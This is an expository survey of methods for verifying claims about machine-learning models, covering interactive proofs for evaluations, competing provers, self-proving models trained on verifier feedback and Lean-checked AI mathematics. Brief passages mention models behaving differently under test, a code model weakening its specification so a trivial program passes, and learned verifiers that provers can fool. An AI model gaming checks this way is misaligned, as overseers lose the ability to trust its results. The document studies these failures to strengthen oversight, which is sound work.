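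Ngo and Kim bound this risk in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can consult. If the interactive protocol has a soundness error of γ and ℓ epochs, and the company evaluates the hash function at most t times, then the soundness error of the published certificate is at most

C(t + ℓ, ℓ) · γ,

where C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from t + ℓ. For fixed t, this factor grows exponentially with the number of epochs until ℓ is comparable to t. With t = 10¹², it is about 10¹² for one epoch, 5 × 10²³ for two and 3 × 10¹¹³ for ten.

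To keep the published error below 5% with one epoch, γ must be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. An algorithm that fails with probability 1/3 can reach this by running 28 copies in parallel and keeping the best result, if a few more queries can identify it. With a thousand epochs it would need about 20,000 copies, and the certificate and the replay would grow in proportion. Ngo and Kim claim their result only for a constant number of epochs. An algorithm could have a single epoch by drawing all its random numbers at the start, but it would then have to succeed even though the company knew all of them when it gave its first answer.

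The certificate for a randomised algorithm is therefore an argument rather than a proof, and t must cover all the hashing a forger could do over several years. The random oracle model is an idealisation, and cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols that are secure in the model but insecure with any real hash function. They still generally regard a proof in the model as strong evidence of security. Certificates for deterministic algorithms need no such assumption and are sound against companies with unlimited computing power.

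### What the user still has to compute

The clinic needs less data but no less computation, because it must replay the whole algorithm. Suppose the company trains a network with a billion weights by 10,000 steps of gradient descent, with one query per weight at each step, or 10¹³ queries in total. With τ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the clinic needs only about 300,000 records to check them, but the certificate takes up about eight terabytes and the clinic has to repeat the entire training run. Mutreja and Shafer point out that a verifier can use standard delegation methods to hand most of its computation to the prover. These methods would bring back either the interaction or a hardness assumption.

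Ngo and Kim also show that no protocol of this type can quickly verify an ε-good hypothesis for every class. If the prover in a statistical query protocol sees the queries and the verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on secret random numbers, the verifier can do all its checking in one final batch. It then needs only about log(k)/τ² records for k queries with tolerance τ. Since PAC verification of a class with VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² records, log(k) must be at least on the order of √d when τ is about as large as ε. The verifier must therefore make 2^Ω(√d) queries, where Ω(√d) means at least some constant times √d.

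Ignoring that constant, a class with d = 10,000 would need 2^100 queries, or about 10³⁰. The constant is small in Mutreja and Shafer's proof of the bound on records, and the proof gives no useful bound until d exceeds about 360,000. A finer tolerance also weakens the result, which no longer rules out a small number of queries once τ is below about ε/d^(1/4). The verifier then needs more records for each query it checks.

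The bound applies only to verifiers that learn about the population through statistical queries. It does not cover the polynomial-time verifier for unions of d intervals, because that verifier's identity test compares records with one another, whereas a statistical query evaluates each record separately.

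## Proving a measured property of a fixed model

A buyer who only wants to know whether a model meets a stated figure, such as a helpfulness rate of 80%, can score the model's answers to a random sample of questions and does not need a lower bound on the best loss. But scoring can be slow. If a doctor needs five minutes to judge each answer, judging 10,000 answers takes more than 800 hours.

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Geoffroy Couteau, Nikolas Melissaris and Tamara Paris show how the company that owns the model (the prover) can do most of the scoring for an auditor (the verifier) that does not trust the company.

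### Turning audit criteria into yes-or-no questions

Their protocols check only claims about the share of a population for which the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes. Each record in the population contains an input, the model's output and any other information the question needs, such as the correct label. Many common criteria can be expressed using a few such shares.

| Criterion | What the auditor asks about each record | Shares to verify |
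|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is the prediction right? | 1 |
| Harmlessness | Does a judge consider the output harmful? | 1 |
| Average-case robustness | Does the prediction change when the input changes slightly? | 1 |
| Calibration at one score, say 70% | Did the model report 70%? Did it report 70% and the event happen? | 2 |
| Statistical parity between two groups | Is the person in this group? Is the person in this group and the prediction positive? | 4 |
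| Equalized odds | The same two questions, separately for each group and each true outcome | 8 |

Ratings can also be reduced to yes-or-no questions. If a judge rates answers from 0 to 10, the auditor draws a random whole-number threshold from 1 to 10 for each answer and checks whether the rating reaches it. A rating of 7 reaches seven of the ten thresholds, so the expected share of ratings that reach their threshold is the average rating divided by 10.

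Criteria that compare groups require more samples when a group is small. The positive rate within a group is the share of all records that are both in the group and positive, divided by the share that are in the group. Dividing by a small share magnifies errors in both estimates. To find the rate to within one percentage point in a group that makes up 2% of records, the auditor needs both shares to within about 0.02 points. As the protocol below shows, that raises the number of samples from roughly 10,000 to 25 million, unless the auditor can draw records directly from the group.

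Choosing a measure also requires judgement. If a model approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point, but the first group's chance of approval is twice the second's. The protocols can verify either measure, and Couteau and colleagues leave the choice to the auditor.

### The owner scores and the auditor spot-checks

Suppose the owner claims a helpfulness rate of 80%. The auditor must, with high probability, accept if the true rate is within 0.5 points of the claim and reject if it is more than 1.5 points away. If the distance is between 0.5 and 1.5 points, the auditor may give either verdict. The tolerance gap g is the difference between these two thresholds, here one point or 0.01. The claim is two-sided, so an owner whose model is helpful 85% of the time should claim 85%.

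The simplest protocol has four steps. The numbers ignore constants.

1. The auditor draws 1/g² = 10,000 random questions from the population and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, scores every answer and returns the scores.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of these scores is more than one point from 80%.
4. The auditor picks 1/g = 100 of the questions at random, runs the model and scores the answers itself. It rejects if any score differs from the owner's.

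Unlike the customer in query delegation, this auditor doesn't need a stock of already checked answers, because it can score any question it chooses after the owner has answered.

To see why a false claim fails, suppose the true rate is below 78.5%. If the sample is large enough, its true average is within a quarter of a point of that rate, so it is below 78.75%. The owner has to report at least 79% to pass the third step, so at least 0.25% of the scores it reports must be false. With the constants in the theorem, a sample of about 350,000 questions keeps the average that accurate with 97.5% probability. About 1,500 random checks then find a false score with 97.5% probability, which gives 95% confidence overall.

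An auditor working alone would need about 74,000 scored answers for the same confidence, by the formula for testing a single model. The owner's help therefore cuts the auditor's scoring by a factor of about 50, but requires collecting nearly five times as many questions. This is worthwhile if questions are cheap and judges are expensive, but not if the questions are patients' records.

The guarantee holds only if the model is the same fixed function whenever either party runs it. It fails if the model behaves differently under test or if the owner can change the model after seeing the auditor's questions.

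### What the auditor cannot avoid

Couteau and colleagues prove that these orders of magnitude are the best possible. To see why the auditor needs on the order of 100 checks, suppose a model fails on an extra 1.5% of inputs and the owner answers as if those failures did not exist. The auditor can discover this only by scoring the answer to one of those inputs, which is unlikely until it has scored on the order of 1/g answers.

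The owner's 10,000 scores are also necessary. An auditor could run both sides of the protocol by itself, so if the two parties together needed far fewer than 1/g² scores, the auditor could estimate the rate from fewer scores than the statistical minimum. The owner also cannot reduce the number of questions the auditor must collect from a real population, however many messages the two exchange. If the true rate is 77.5%, a dishonest owner can send exactly the messages an honest one would send at 79.5%, so the auditor can tell the two populations apart only from its own questions.

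The constants leave a much larger gap. In this example, the lower bound shows only that the auditor needs about 660 questions, while the protocol uses 350,000.

The bound on the number of questions also weakens when the claimed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the owner claims that the model never gives a harmful answer, the auditor can score 300 random answers and accept if none is harmful. A model with a harm rate above 1% passes less than 5% of the time. This test needs on the order of 1/g questions instead of 1/g². However, an owner whose model has a true harm rate of 0.3% would usually fail, and harmful answers far rarer than the gap g go undetected.

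### Generated test questions

If a program generates the questions, the auditor needs to run it only 1/g times instead of 1/g², because nobody has to collect or transmit the sample. The program turns a random string into a question, and both parties can run it on any string. The auditor sends the owner a short seed that determines a list of 10,000 strings. The owner generates and scores all 10,000 questions, but the auditor generates only the 100 it wants to check.

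In one version, the owner sends only the total of the 10,000 scores. Suppose the true total is 7,900 and the owner claims 8,000, an excess of 0.01 per answer. The owner must then state totals for each half of the list that add up to 8,000. The auditor picks a half at random, asks the owner to split it the same way, and continues until a single answer remains. If the owner puts all the excess in one half, the auditor reaches that half only half the time, but the excess per answer there is twice as large. The average excess therefore stays at 0.01 however the owner divides it, and the owner's final claim about a single answer is wrong with probability at least 1%. Each descent takes about 14 splits and requires the auditor to compute one score. After 300 descents, the probability that the owner has escaped detection is at most 5%.

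One set of questions can also serve many auditors. The owner fixes the model, the generator and the scoring rules before a lottery draw determines the random strings. The owner then scores the questions once, and any auditor can check the result with on the order of 1/g scores. Checking 100 criteria on the same set instead of one raises the number of questions from about 350,000 to about 720,000 with the theorem's constants, although each criterion that needs a human judge still needs its own scores. Each auditor must keep its choice of spot checks secret until the owner has answered.

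The certificate, however, applies only to the generated questions. If the generated and real populations are at total variation distance τ, their overall rates differ by at most τ, but rates within small groups can differ by much more. For a group that makes up 5% of generated records, and τ = 0.01, the bound that Couteau and colleagues give allows a difference of 2 × 0.01/(0.05 − 0.01), or 50 percentage points. Their protocols do not measure τ.

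### When the two parties' judges disagree

A mismatch proves dishonesty only if both parties would give every answer the same score. Two panels of doctors following the same instructions will sometimes differ on whether an answer is helpful. Couteau and colleagues model the panels as two fixed scoring rules and call their average disagreement κ. For yes-or-no scores, κ is the share of answers on which the panels differ. The auditor must use its own panel to check a claim about the rate according to the owner's panel.

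The disagreement blurs both ends of the tolerance gap. An acceptable claim can look worse by κ when the auditor's panel does the scoring, and an unacceptable one can look better by κ. The gap that the auditor can see is therefore

η = g − 2κ.

The auditor can no longer reject at the first mismatch, so it counts mismatches. If g is 1% and κ is 0.4%, an honest owner's scores differ from the auditor's on about 0.4% of checks, while a false claim leads to mismatches on at least about 0.6%. The auditor rejects if the mismatch rate exceeds 0.5%. To tell the two rates apart, it needs on the order of g/η² = 0.01/0.002² = 2,500 scores, compared with 100 when the panels always agree. The owner's scores and the auditor's sample both rise to 1/η², or 250,000. With the constants in the theorem and 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 330,000 scores and 44 million questions.

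At κ = 0.5% the gap is zero, so the protocol guarantees nothing. For yes-or-no scores, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work above this point, whatever resources the two parties use. If the auditor's panel finds 80% of answers helpful, the owner's panel might find 80% + κ or 80% − κ helpful. These two rates are 2κ apart, and if one is acceptable and the other is not, the auditor cannot distinguish them by any measurement.

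This restriction is severe for judgements about helpfulness or harm. If two panels disagree on 5% of answers, g must exceed ten points. With a gap of 12 points, the auditor needs only on the order of 300 scores, but it may have to accept or reject on differences that a buyer would consider large. The protocol also assumes the bound on κ without checking it.

Auditing graded scores takes fewer scores when the panels are always close. Suppose two judges score from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1. If the auditor counts only differences larger than 0.1, then at η = 0.01 the leading term in the number of scores falls from about 2,100 to 100.

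Couteau and colleagues allow the disagreement to occur wherever it does the most damage, while concurrent work by Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser studies random noise. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, the concurrent work finds proofs for a broad class of computations if the honest prover's data is clean and the noise rate is known. In other cases, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some simple computations have no such proof.

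### Claims about the population itself

An owner might offer to prove that its generated questions resemble the real ones. This is a claim about a distribution, so the work required depends on N, the number of possible outcomes. In the protocol from Chiesa and Gur's *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (2017), the prover sends a complete description of the distribution. The verifier checks the description against about √N/ρ² samples of its own, where ρ is the tolerance gap, and computes everything else from the description. For records with thirty yes-or-no features and ρ = 0.1, the verifier needs on the order of three million samples and has to read a description containing a billion numbers.

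Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum have worked on shortening the message. Their *Verifying the Unseen* (2022) and a follow-up a year later cover label-invariant properties, which do not change when outcomes swap names, such as the entropy and the number of distinct outcomes. These proofs hold against provers with unlimited computing power. The number of samples and bits they need grows roughly as √N, but also with a large power of 1/ρ. A 2024 protocol handles any property that a program can check with limited memory or in few parallel steps. It also holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but its requirements grow faster than N^0.9, which is above 100 million for the thirty features.

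Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, give a protocol for verifying almost every property of practical interest. The only condition is that a polynomial-time program, given a full description of a distribution, could approximate the distribution's distance from the property. The protocol takes four messages, and the verifier's samples, communication and running time all grow roughly as √N/ρ².

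This protocol is an argument whose soundness assumes collision-resistant hashing. As in Kilian's protocol, the prover commits to its description Q with a short hash, so it cannot switch to another description halfway through. The verifier can then ask for the probability of any outcome under Q, or for a random draw from Q, and use its own samples to check that Q is close to the real distribution. The hashing assumption makes the message short but does not reduce the number of samples, since Chiesa and Gur's protocol needs about as many without it.

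In all these protocols the honest prover still needs about N samples. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, show that for several properties the honest prover needs on the order of N samples unless the verifier uses about as many as a tester without a prover. One such property is whether a distribution is uniform over some unknown subset of the outcomes. Testing it without a prover takes on the order of N^(2/3) samples, so when N is a billion, the tester needs about a million samples and the honest prover about a billion.

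A prover with few samples cannot reduce the number of samples the verifier needs, because the verifier could have made up the prover's message. Suppose the honest prover draws few samples and sends them all, which is the most it could reveal. A tester examining an unknown distribution D can mix it half and half with a known uniform distribution over other outcomes and randomly rename all the outcomes. It then invents the prover's samples, using only outcomes from the known half and copying the usual pattern of repeats. If D has the property, the invented message looks just like an honest one, so the verifier accepts. If D is far from having it, the message is one a cheating prover could send, so the verifier rejects. The tester gets the right answer using only the verifier's samples from D, so the verifier must need as many samples as a tester.

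The same holds for the probability that k random draws coincide. The number of distinct outcomes and the distance from uniform are already hard to test, and for them too, if the verifier draws substantially fewer than N samples, the honest prover must draw on the order of N. The result covers arguments as well as proofs, so hardness assumptions do not help. In a comment on Herman and Rothblum's result, Goldreich reports that he and Rothblum have found properties whose honest provers need few samples, but only unnatural ones.

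This result does not apply to an average score, because the auditor can check any individual answer. The owner's work depends on g and not on the number of possible questions, so 10,000 scores are enough whether there are a thousand possible questions or 2^100. Certifying that generated questions match real ones does, in general, depend on that number, N. For free-text questions to a chatbot, N is so large that neither √N nor N samples can be collected, unless the owner can show that only a limited set of questions ever occurs.

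### Two competing provers

A buyer choosing between two models may have access to both suppliers. In *Refereed Learning*, Ran Canetti, Ephraim Linder and Connor Wagaman assume that at least one of two provers follows the protocol, and the verifier does not know which. Their motivating example is software that predicts how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can require synthesising and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope.

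The verifier sends the same random inputs to both provers, and each reports the true label and both models' predictions. If the reports agree everywhere, they are correct, because one prover is honest. If they differ, the verifier picks a single point of disagreement, checks it itself, and from then on relies on the prover that was right. To choose a model whose loss is within one point of the better one, the verifier needs on the order of 10,000 unlabelled inputs with or without provers. The difference lies in how many true labels it must obtain, ignoring constants:

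| Help available | True labels the verifier obtains |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| One untrusted prover | 100 |
| Two competing provers | 1 |

The verifier can also reduce the number of experiments the provers run by accepting a looser comparison. If the chosen model's loss may be up to 1.5 times the better model's loss, plus one point, about 500 unlabelled inputs are enough, and the provers need the true label for only about five of them.

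Competing provers can also help a verifier compare two very accurate models, which a single prover cannot do with comparable resources. Suppose one model errs on one input in a billion and the other on three. A random sample of any reasonable size would show no errors. Only inputs on which the two models differ affect the comparison, so Canetti and colleagues give a protocol that lets the verifier draw random inputs from that set and be sure that neither prover has tampered with the selection. About 100 such inputs are enough to pick a model whose loss is at most about 1.1 times the better one's, still with a single query to the true labels. This holds when all inputs are equally likely and every error counts the same. For other distributions and ways of measuring error, the factor rises to just over 3.

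An honest prover with no prior knowledge of the models may have to run them on every possible input, which means about 10^30 runs for 100-bit inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that exponential work is unavoidable for a general protocol that treats the models as black boxes. Even a prover with the models' full code would need exponential time in general, unless well-known hard problems such as 3SAT are easier than computer scientists believe.

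This method works only if the provers do not collude. Two suppliers that agree on the same false labels would never trigger a check. They would have little reason to collude when only one can win the contract, but more if both want to hide a weakness that their models share. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, relies on a similar rivalry. *Verification of Statistical Properties* uses several provers differently, extending Chiesa and Gur's definition to provers that cannot see one another's messages.

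### Claims about the influence of training data

Some claims about a fixed model that look like measurements require a comparison with the best possible result. Data attribution gives each training example a score, so that the sum of the scores in any subset of the data predicts what the model would do if trained only on that subset. A company might use the scores to pay the people who supplied the data. Computing the scores takes a lot of computation, because each observation requires training a new model. One well-known study trained three million small image classifiers to attribute predictions to a standard set of images.

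In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Ari Karchmer, Martin Pawelczyk and Seth Neel explain why a data supplier can't adequately check the company's scores just by retraining the model on a few random subsets and measuring the scores' prediction error. Suppose the supplier measures a mean squared error of 0.22. The best possible scores might have an error of 0.022, and the company might have halved every score to halve its payments. The supplier also needs to know how much lower the error could have been, as the clinic did with a 15% loss.

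Here the best achievable error is easier to find, because the prediction is a simple sum. An existing algorithm estimates it without finding the best scores. Ignoring constants, the algorithm needs 1/ε³ retrainings, and delegation cuts this to 1/ε², so the supplier has to do about 100 at ε = 0.1. That number does not depend on how many training examples there are, and the guarantee holds even if the company has unlimited computing power. An honest company that can only approximate the best scores may still fail if ε is too small.

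Retraining a small image classifier a hundred times is feasible, but almost no one who supplied data for a large language model could retrain it even once.

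## Models that prove each answer

A company may prove that its model gives helpful answers 80% of the time, but a doctor who has asked it one question still doesn't know whether the reply is among the other 20%. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training "self-proving models", which give a proof with each answer. A fixed program checks the proof, so a user can judge that answer without knowing the model's average accuracy.

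### Soundness on every question, proofs on most

In the definition, a function F* gives the correct answer F*(x) to every question x. The verifier V is an efficient program that a person writes for this one kind of question. It receives x and an answer y, may send the prover queries over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects the answer. On every question, V must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always get it to accept the correct answer, and sound, meaning that no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer with probability above s, the soundness error.

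Neither condition depends on the trained model. Amit and colleagues define the model's Verifiability as the probability that V accepts when x is a random question from some distribution and the model supplies both the answer and the proof. A model is β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β. Since V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. For β = 96% and s = 1%, this is at least 95%.

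Anyone can measure β, even if nobody knows the correct answers, by running V on the model's answers to a random sample of questions and counting how many it accepts.

Soundness has to cover every question and every prover because the user has a specific question and may not know what produced the answer. A person can prove soundness once, by analysing the verifier's code, and that proof stays valid even if the company retrains the model or a thief replaces it. PAC verification is sound only if the clinic's records come from its own population. Here, a change in the questions users ask can make the model's proofs fail more often, but it doesn't affect soundness.

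The definition measures the model's success on average, because a trained model can't be expected to succeed on every question. The completeness condition guarantees only that a perfect prover succeeds, so a nearly perfect one may fail, since a single wrong digit can ruin a proof. When that happens, the user loses an answer that may have been correct, which usually does less harm than trusting a wrong one.

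If s is above zero, a user who keeps asking until V accepts gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted. With s = 1%, a prover that is always wrong could get a wrong answer accepted within 100 attempts with probability up to 63%. Repeating the proof for each answer lowers s, and for some verifiers s is exactly zero.

Amit and colleagues also allow questions with several correct answers, or none. They also consider a version in which V must reject an answer only if its error exceeds a threshold. The same soundness condition then guarantees that an accepted answer is approximately correct.

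### The greatest common divisor

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 the model answers 53 and gives two coefficients, 1 and −1, as its proof. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 53 divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. The coefficients produce the answer: 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor, so the greatest common divisor is at least 53. The second shows that it is at most 53, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53.

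The same reasoning rules out every wrong answer. An answer that is too large fails the first check. For example, the coefficients 2 and −2 do produce 106, but 106 does not divide 159. An answer that is too small may pass the first check, as 1 does, but then no coefficients can produce it, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The answer 51 fails both checks. The soundness error is therefore zero, however much computing power the prover has. (The verifier must also insist on a positive answer, or −53 would pass.)

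An honest prover can always find coefficients with the Euclidean algorithm, which computes the greatest common divisor by repeated division with remainder and can produce the coefficients as it runs. For 46 and 39 they are −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = −506 + 507 = 1. For two 1,000-digit numbers, the algorithm typically takes about two thousand divisions, while the verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

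Other verifiers need random choices. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with a thousand rows and columns. The verifier can fill a column r with random zeros and ones and check that A(Br) equals Cr. This takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes a billion. If C is wrong, the check fails with probability at least 1/2, so a wrong C passes 20 independent checks with probability less than one in a million.

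### Training a model to prove its answers

Ordinary training by gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the result. A verifier outputs only a yes or no at the end, and the function it computes need not be smooth. Amit and colleagues give two ways around this problem.

In Transcript Learning, the trainer collects records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. If the proof system has an efficient honest prover, the trainer can run it to produce these transcripts. Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes start from a proof and work back to the question. For example, one way to certify a prime number p uses the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large, but the trainer can choose the factors first. Since 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43 is prime, the trainer can add 43 to the training data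 with 2, 3 and 7 as its proof. A model trained this way may learn patterns specific to how the examples were generated and do worse on questions that arise in other ways.

Transcript Learning increases the model's agreement with the transcripts, which is the probability that its messages exactly match the honest prover's. Agreement is never higher than Verifiability, because the verifier accepts every message in the transcripts and may accept others. For 212 and 159, the coefficients −2 and 3 are also a valid proof, since −424 + 477 = 53. If the transcript contains 1 and −1, a model that always gave −2 and 3 would have zero agreement on this question, but the verifier would always accept its answer.

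Amit and colleagues prove that the method works under four assumptions:

- Agreement is a concave function of the weights, so that training cannot get stuck on a lower peak.
- A change in the weights changes the logarithms of the model's output probabilities by at most L times as much.
- Some setting of the weights, of size at most B, reaches agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens (the units of text that the model produces) in each proof.

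Training on 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts then gives a model whose expected Verifiability is at least 1 − ε. Halving the proof length cuts the number of transcripts to a quarter. The first assumption is false for neural networks in general, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem does not predict how many transcripts a real model needs. Some form of the third assumption is necessary, because training can succeed only if suitable weights exist.

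The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no transcripts. The model answers a random question and tries to prove its answer, and the trainer runs the verifier. If the verifier accepts, the trainer adjusts the weights to make that exchange more likely; otherwise, the weights stay the same. Amit and colleagues prove that these adjustments point, on average, in the direction that raises Verifiability fastest. They do not prove that the method converges.

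Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback is modeled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences. A program's verdict is much easier to obtain than a person's, but it doesn't show what went wrong in a failed proof, so a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would learn something only that often. Amit and colleagues therefore start with a model that Transcript Learning has already made moderately successful.

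### Results at small scale

The experiment used a transformer (the type of network used in current language models) with 6.3 million parameters. It was trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested on 1,000 new pairs. Transcript Learning ran for 100,000 steps with 1,024 examples each. An annotated version also trained the model on the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm before each proof, though the verifier still received only the answer and the two coefficients.

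| Training | Correct answers | Accepted proofs | Correct but unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | 99.8% |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The model trained only on answers makes the fewest mistakes, about two in 1,000, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. The annotated model makes about 14 mistakes in 1,000, and the verifier rejects all of them, along with about 26 correct answers that come with faulty proofs. This leaves the user with about 960 answers that are certainly right.

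Reinforcement learning was by far the slowest method. It took four million steps and more than a month on a single graphics processor to raise Verifiability from below 50% to 78.3% (79.3% in the paper's running text), while an annotated run took about 75 minutes.

The annotated models did more than copy the steps of the Euclidean algorithm. At every cutoff, they proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm finishes within the number of steps shown in training.

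This 2024 work was a small test of the training methods on a problem that the Euclidean algorithm already solves faster and without errors. Each new kind of question also needs a separate model. Self-proving models would be more useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, where no efficient honest prover exists to supply the transcripts.

Mathematical proof is such a problem, and the approach has since grown most there. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Models that write such proofs existed before 2024, and Amit and colleagues count them as self-proving models for particular proof systems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how the DeepSeek-Prover series combines self-training on proofs that the checker has accepted with reinforcement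 learning from the checker's results, much like the two methods above. Another system, Goedel-Prover-V2, has versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the greatest-common-divisor model.

Other researchers train models against program verifiers, which check that code meets a written specification. A model that could edit the specification might weaken it. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore keeps the specification fixed and lets an audit of the submitted code override the verifier's result.

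### When the verifier is also learned

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a verifier, so some researchers train one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded when its verdict matches the true label, and the prover is rewarded for something else, such as getting the verifier to accept. Ideally, training reaches an equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that equilibrium is a valid proof system.

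*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that equilibria of the original game, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, do not always correspond to valid proof systems. They do correspond if the prover must use a fixed message for each question and the verifier may randomize only among fixed decision rules. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may be invalid and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium, even when the verifier commits to its strategy first.

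Averages can produce both failures. Suppose half of all claims are false and the verifier can run only one of two tests, both of which accept every true claim.

| Test | False claims it accepts | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | One rare type (0.1% of all claims), every time | 0.1% |
| B | Any false claim, with probability 1/3 | About 17% |

A verifier that minimises its average error chooses test A, but a prover with a claim of the rare type can fool that test every time, so repeating it doesn't help. Test B is a valid proof system, because repeating it 20 times reduces the error on every false claim to less than one in a billion.

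Hammond and Adam-Day propose protocols with more rounds and more provers, and consider training the verifier to minimise its worst error instead of its average error. In practice, this means the worst error on a finite set of labelled examples. A verifier that makes no mistakes on 100,000 examples may still fail on others, which a prover has an incentive to find.

Training can still make models easier to check. Hammond and Adam-Day report that when Kirchner and colleagues trained language models in the original game, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But a model can find the right answer and still fail to prove it, as in the greatest-common-divisor experiment. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore divides the work between two models. One finds a solution, and the other rewrites it in a form the verifier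 can check, without changing the answer.

Some guarantees for learned verifiers are weaker than a theorem about every question but stronger than a test score. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives conditions under which a learned verifier rejects any faulty chain of reasoning, however misleading, as long as the problems come from a fixed distribution.

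| Verifier | Questions covered | Proofs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a proof of soundness | All | All |
| Learned, under the conditions just described | Random questions from one distribution | All |
| Learned in a game, or an existing model used as a judge | The test questions, on average | Those the tested provers gave |

The last row describes most current systems. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one language model question another, without further training, and tests only whether the answers that survive questioning are more reliable in practice. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ran simulations of this kind on two sets of difficult exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

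Zhang and colleagues also point out that judges with good average performance can have systematic biases, such as favouring longer answers. These biases matter most during training. Reinforcement learning against a sound verifier rarely rewards a wrong answer, and never does if s is zero. A learned verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers will reward some of them, and each reward makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The 1% rate was measured on the model before this training, and the rate for the trained model may be far higher.

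Researchers also have to choose the verifier's training data carefully. *On Learning Verifiers* considers the verifier's mistakes on any chain of reasoning, but a verifier that sends feedback also changes what the other model writes next. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that training a verifier to copy a perfect verifier's verdicts can fail for this reason, in a case where training it through interaction with the other model succeeds.

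### Machine-checked mathematics

Machine-checked proofs now cover some of the research mathematics that AI systems produce. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many include Lean versions of their proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain issues.

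Errors turned up within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would catch a sign error that invalidated a step in a formal proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

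For the results with Lean versions, a reader can rely on the checker, as in the greatest-common-divisor example. The question is a formal statement, the answer is "true", and the proof is a file that Lean accepts or rejects. The soundness error is zero unless Lean has a bug. For the other results, readers have an answer and an explanation but no program that can check them, like Bob, a student whom Amit and colleagues imagine asking a chatbot for help with algebra. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) noted that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

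The 42% is not the model's Verifiability, because OpenAI selected the results it published and the problems were not a random sample of any stated population. OpenAI also plans to add more Lean versions, so the figure partly depends on how many it has completed so far.

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean with contradictory hypotheses, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. A person therefore still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, which usually takes much less work than checking the proof. Lean also doesn't establish that a result is new. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model produced ten results and then a Lean proof of each. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting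 results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Questions without a fixed verifier

The main objection to self-proving models is that most things people ask for, such as a summary of a report or a treatment plan, have no fixed verifier. Someone must first define the correct answer precisely, then design a proof system and prove it sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the work of Amit and colleagues as training models to prove the results of computations that already have interactive proofs.

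One reply is that more questions have verifiers than it seems. The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum covers any computation that can run in a small number of parallel steps, and later protocols cover computations that need polynomial time and little memory. If someone can write a program within these limits that computes the correct answer, a fast verifier exists. Search problems are often easier, because the answer can be its own proof. A timetable without clashes, a route under 100 kilometres and the factors of a large number take far less work to check than to find.

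People can also make answers to new questions provable by writing the questions formally, as mathematicians have done with Lean and programmers with specifications. But a formal version may leave out something that mattered in the original question, and verifying a proof of the formal version won't reveal the omission. Hammond and Adam-Day train their verifiers for this reason. In their main example, a model writes code from instructions that are impractical to turn into a formal specification.

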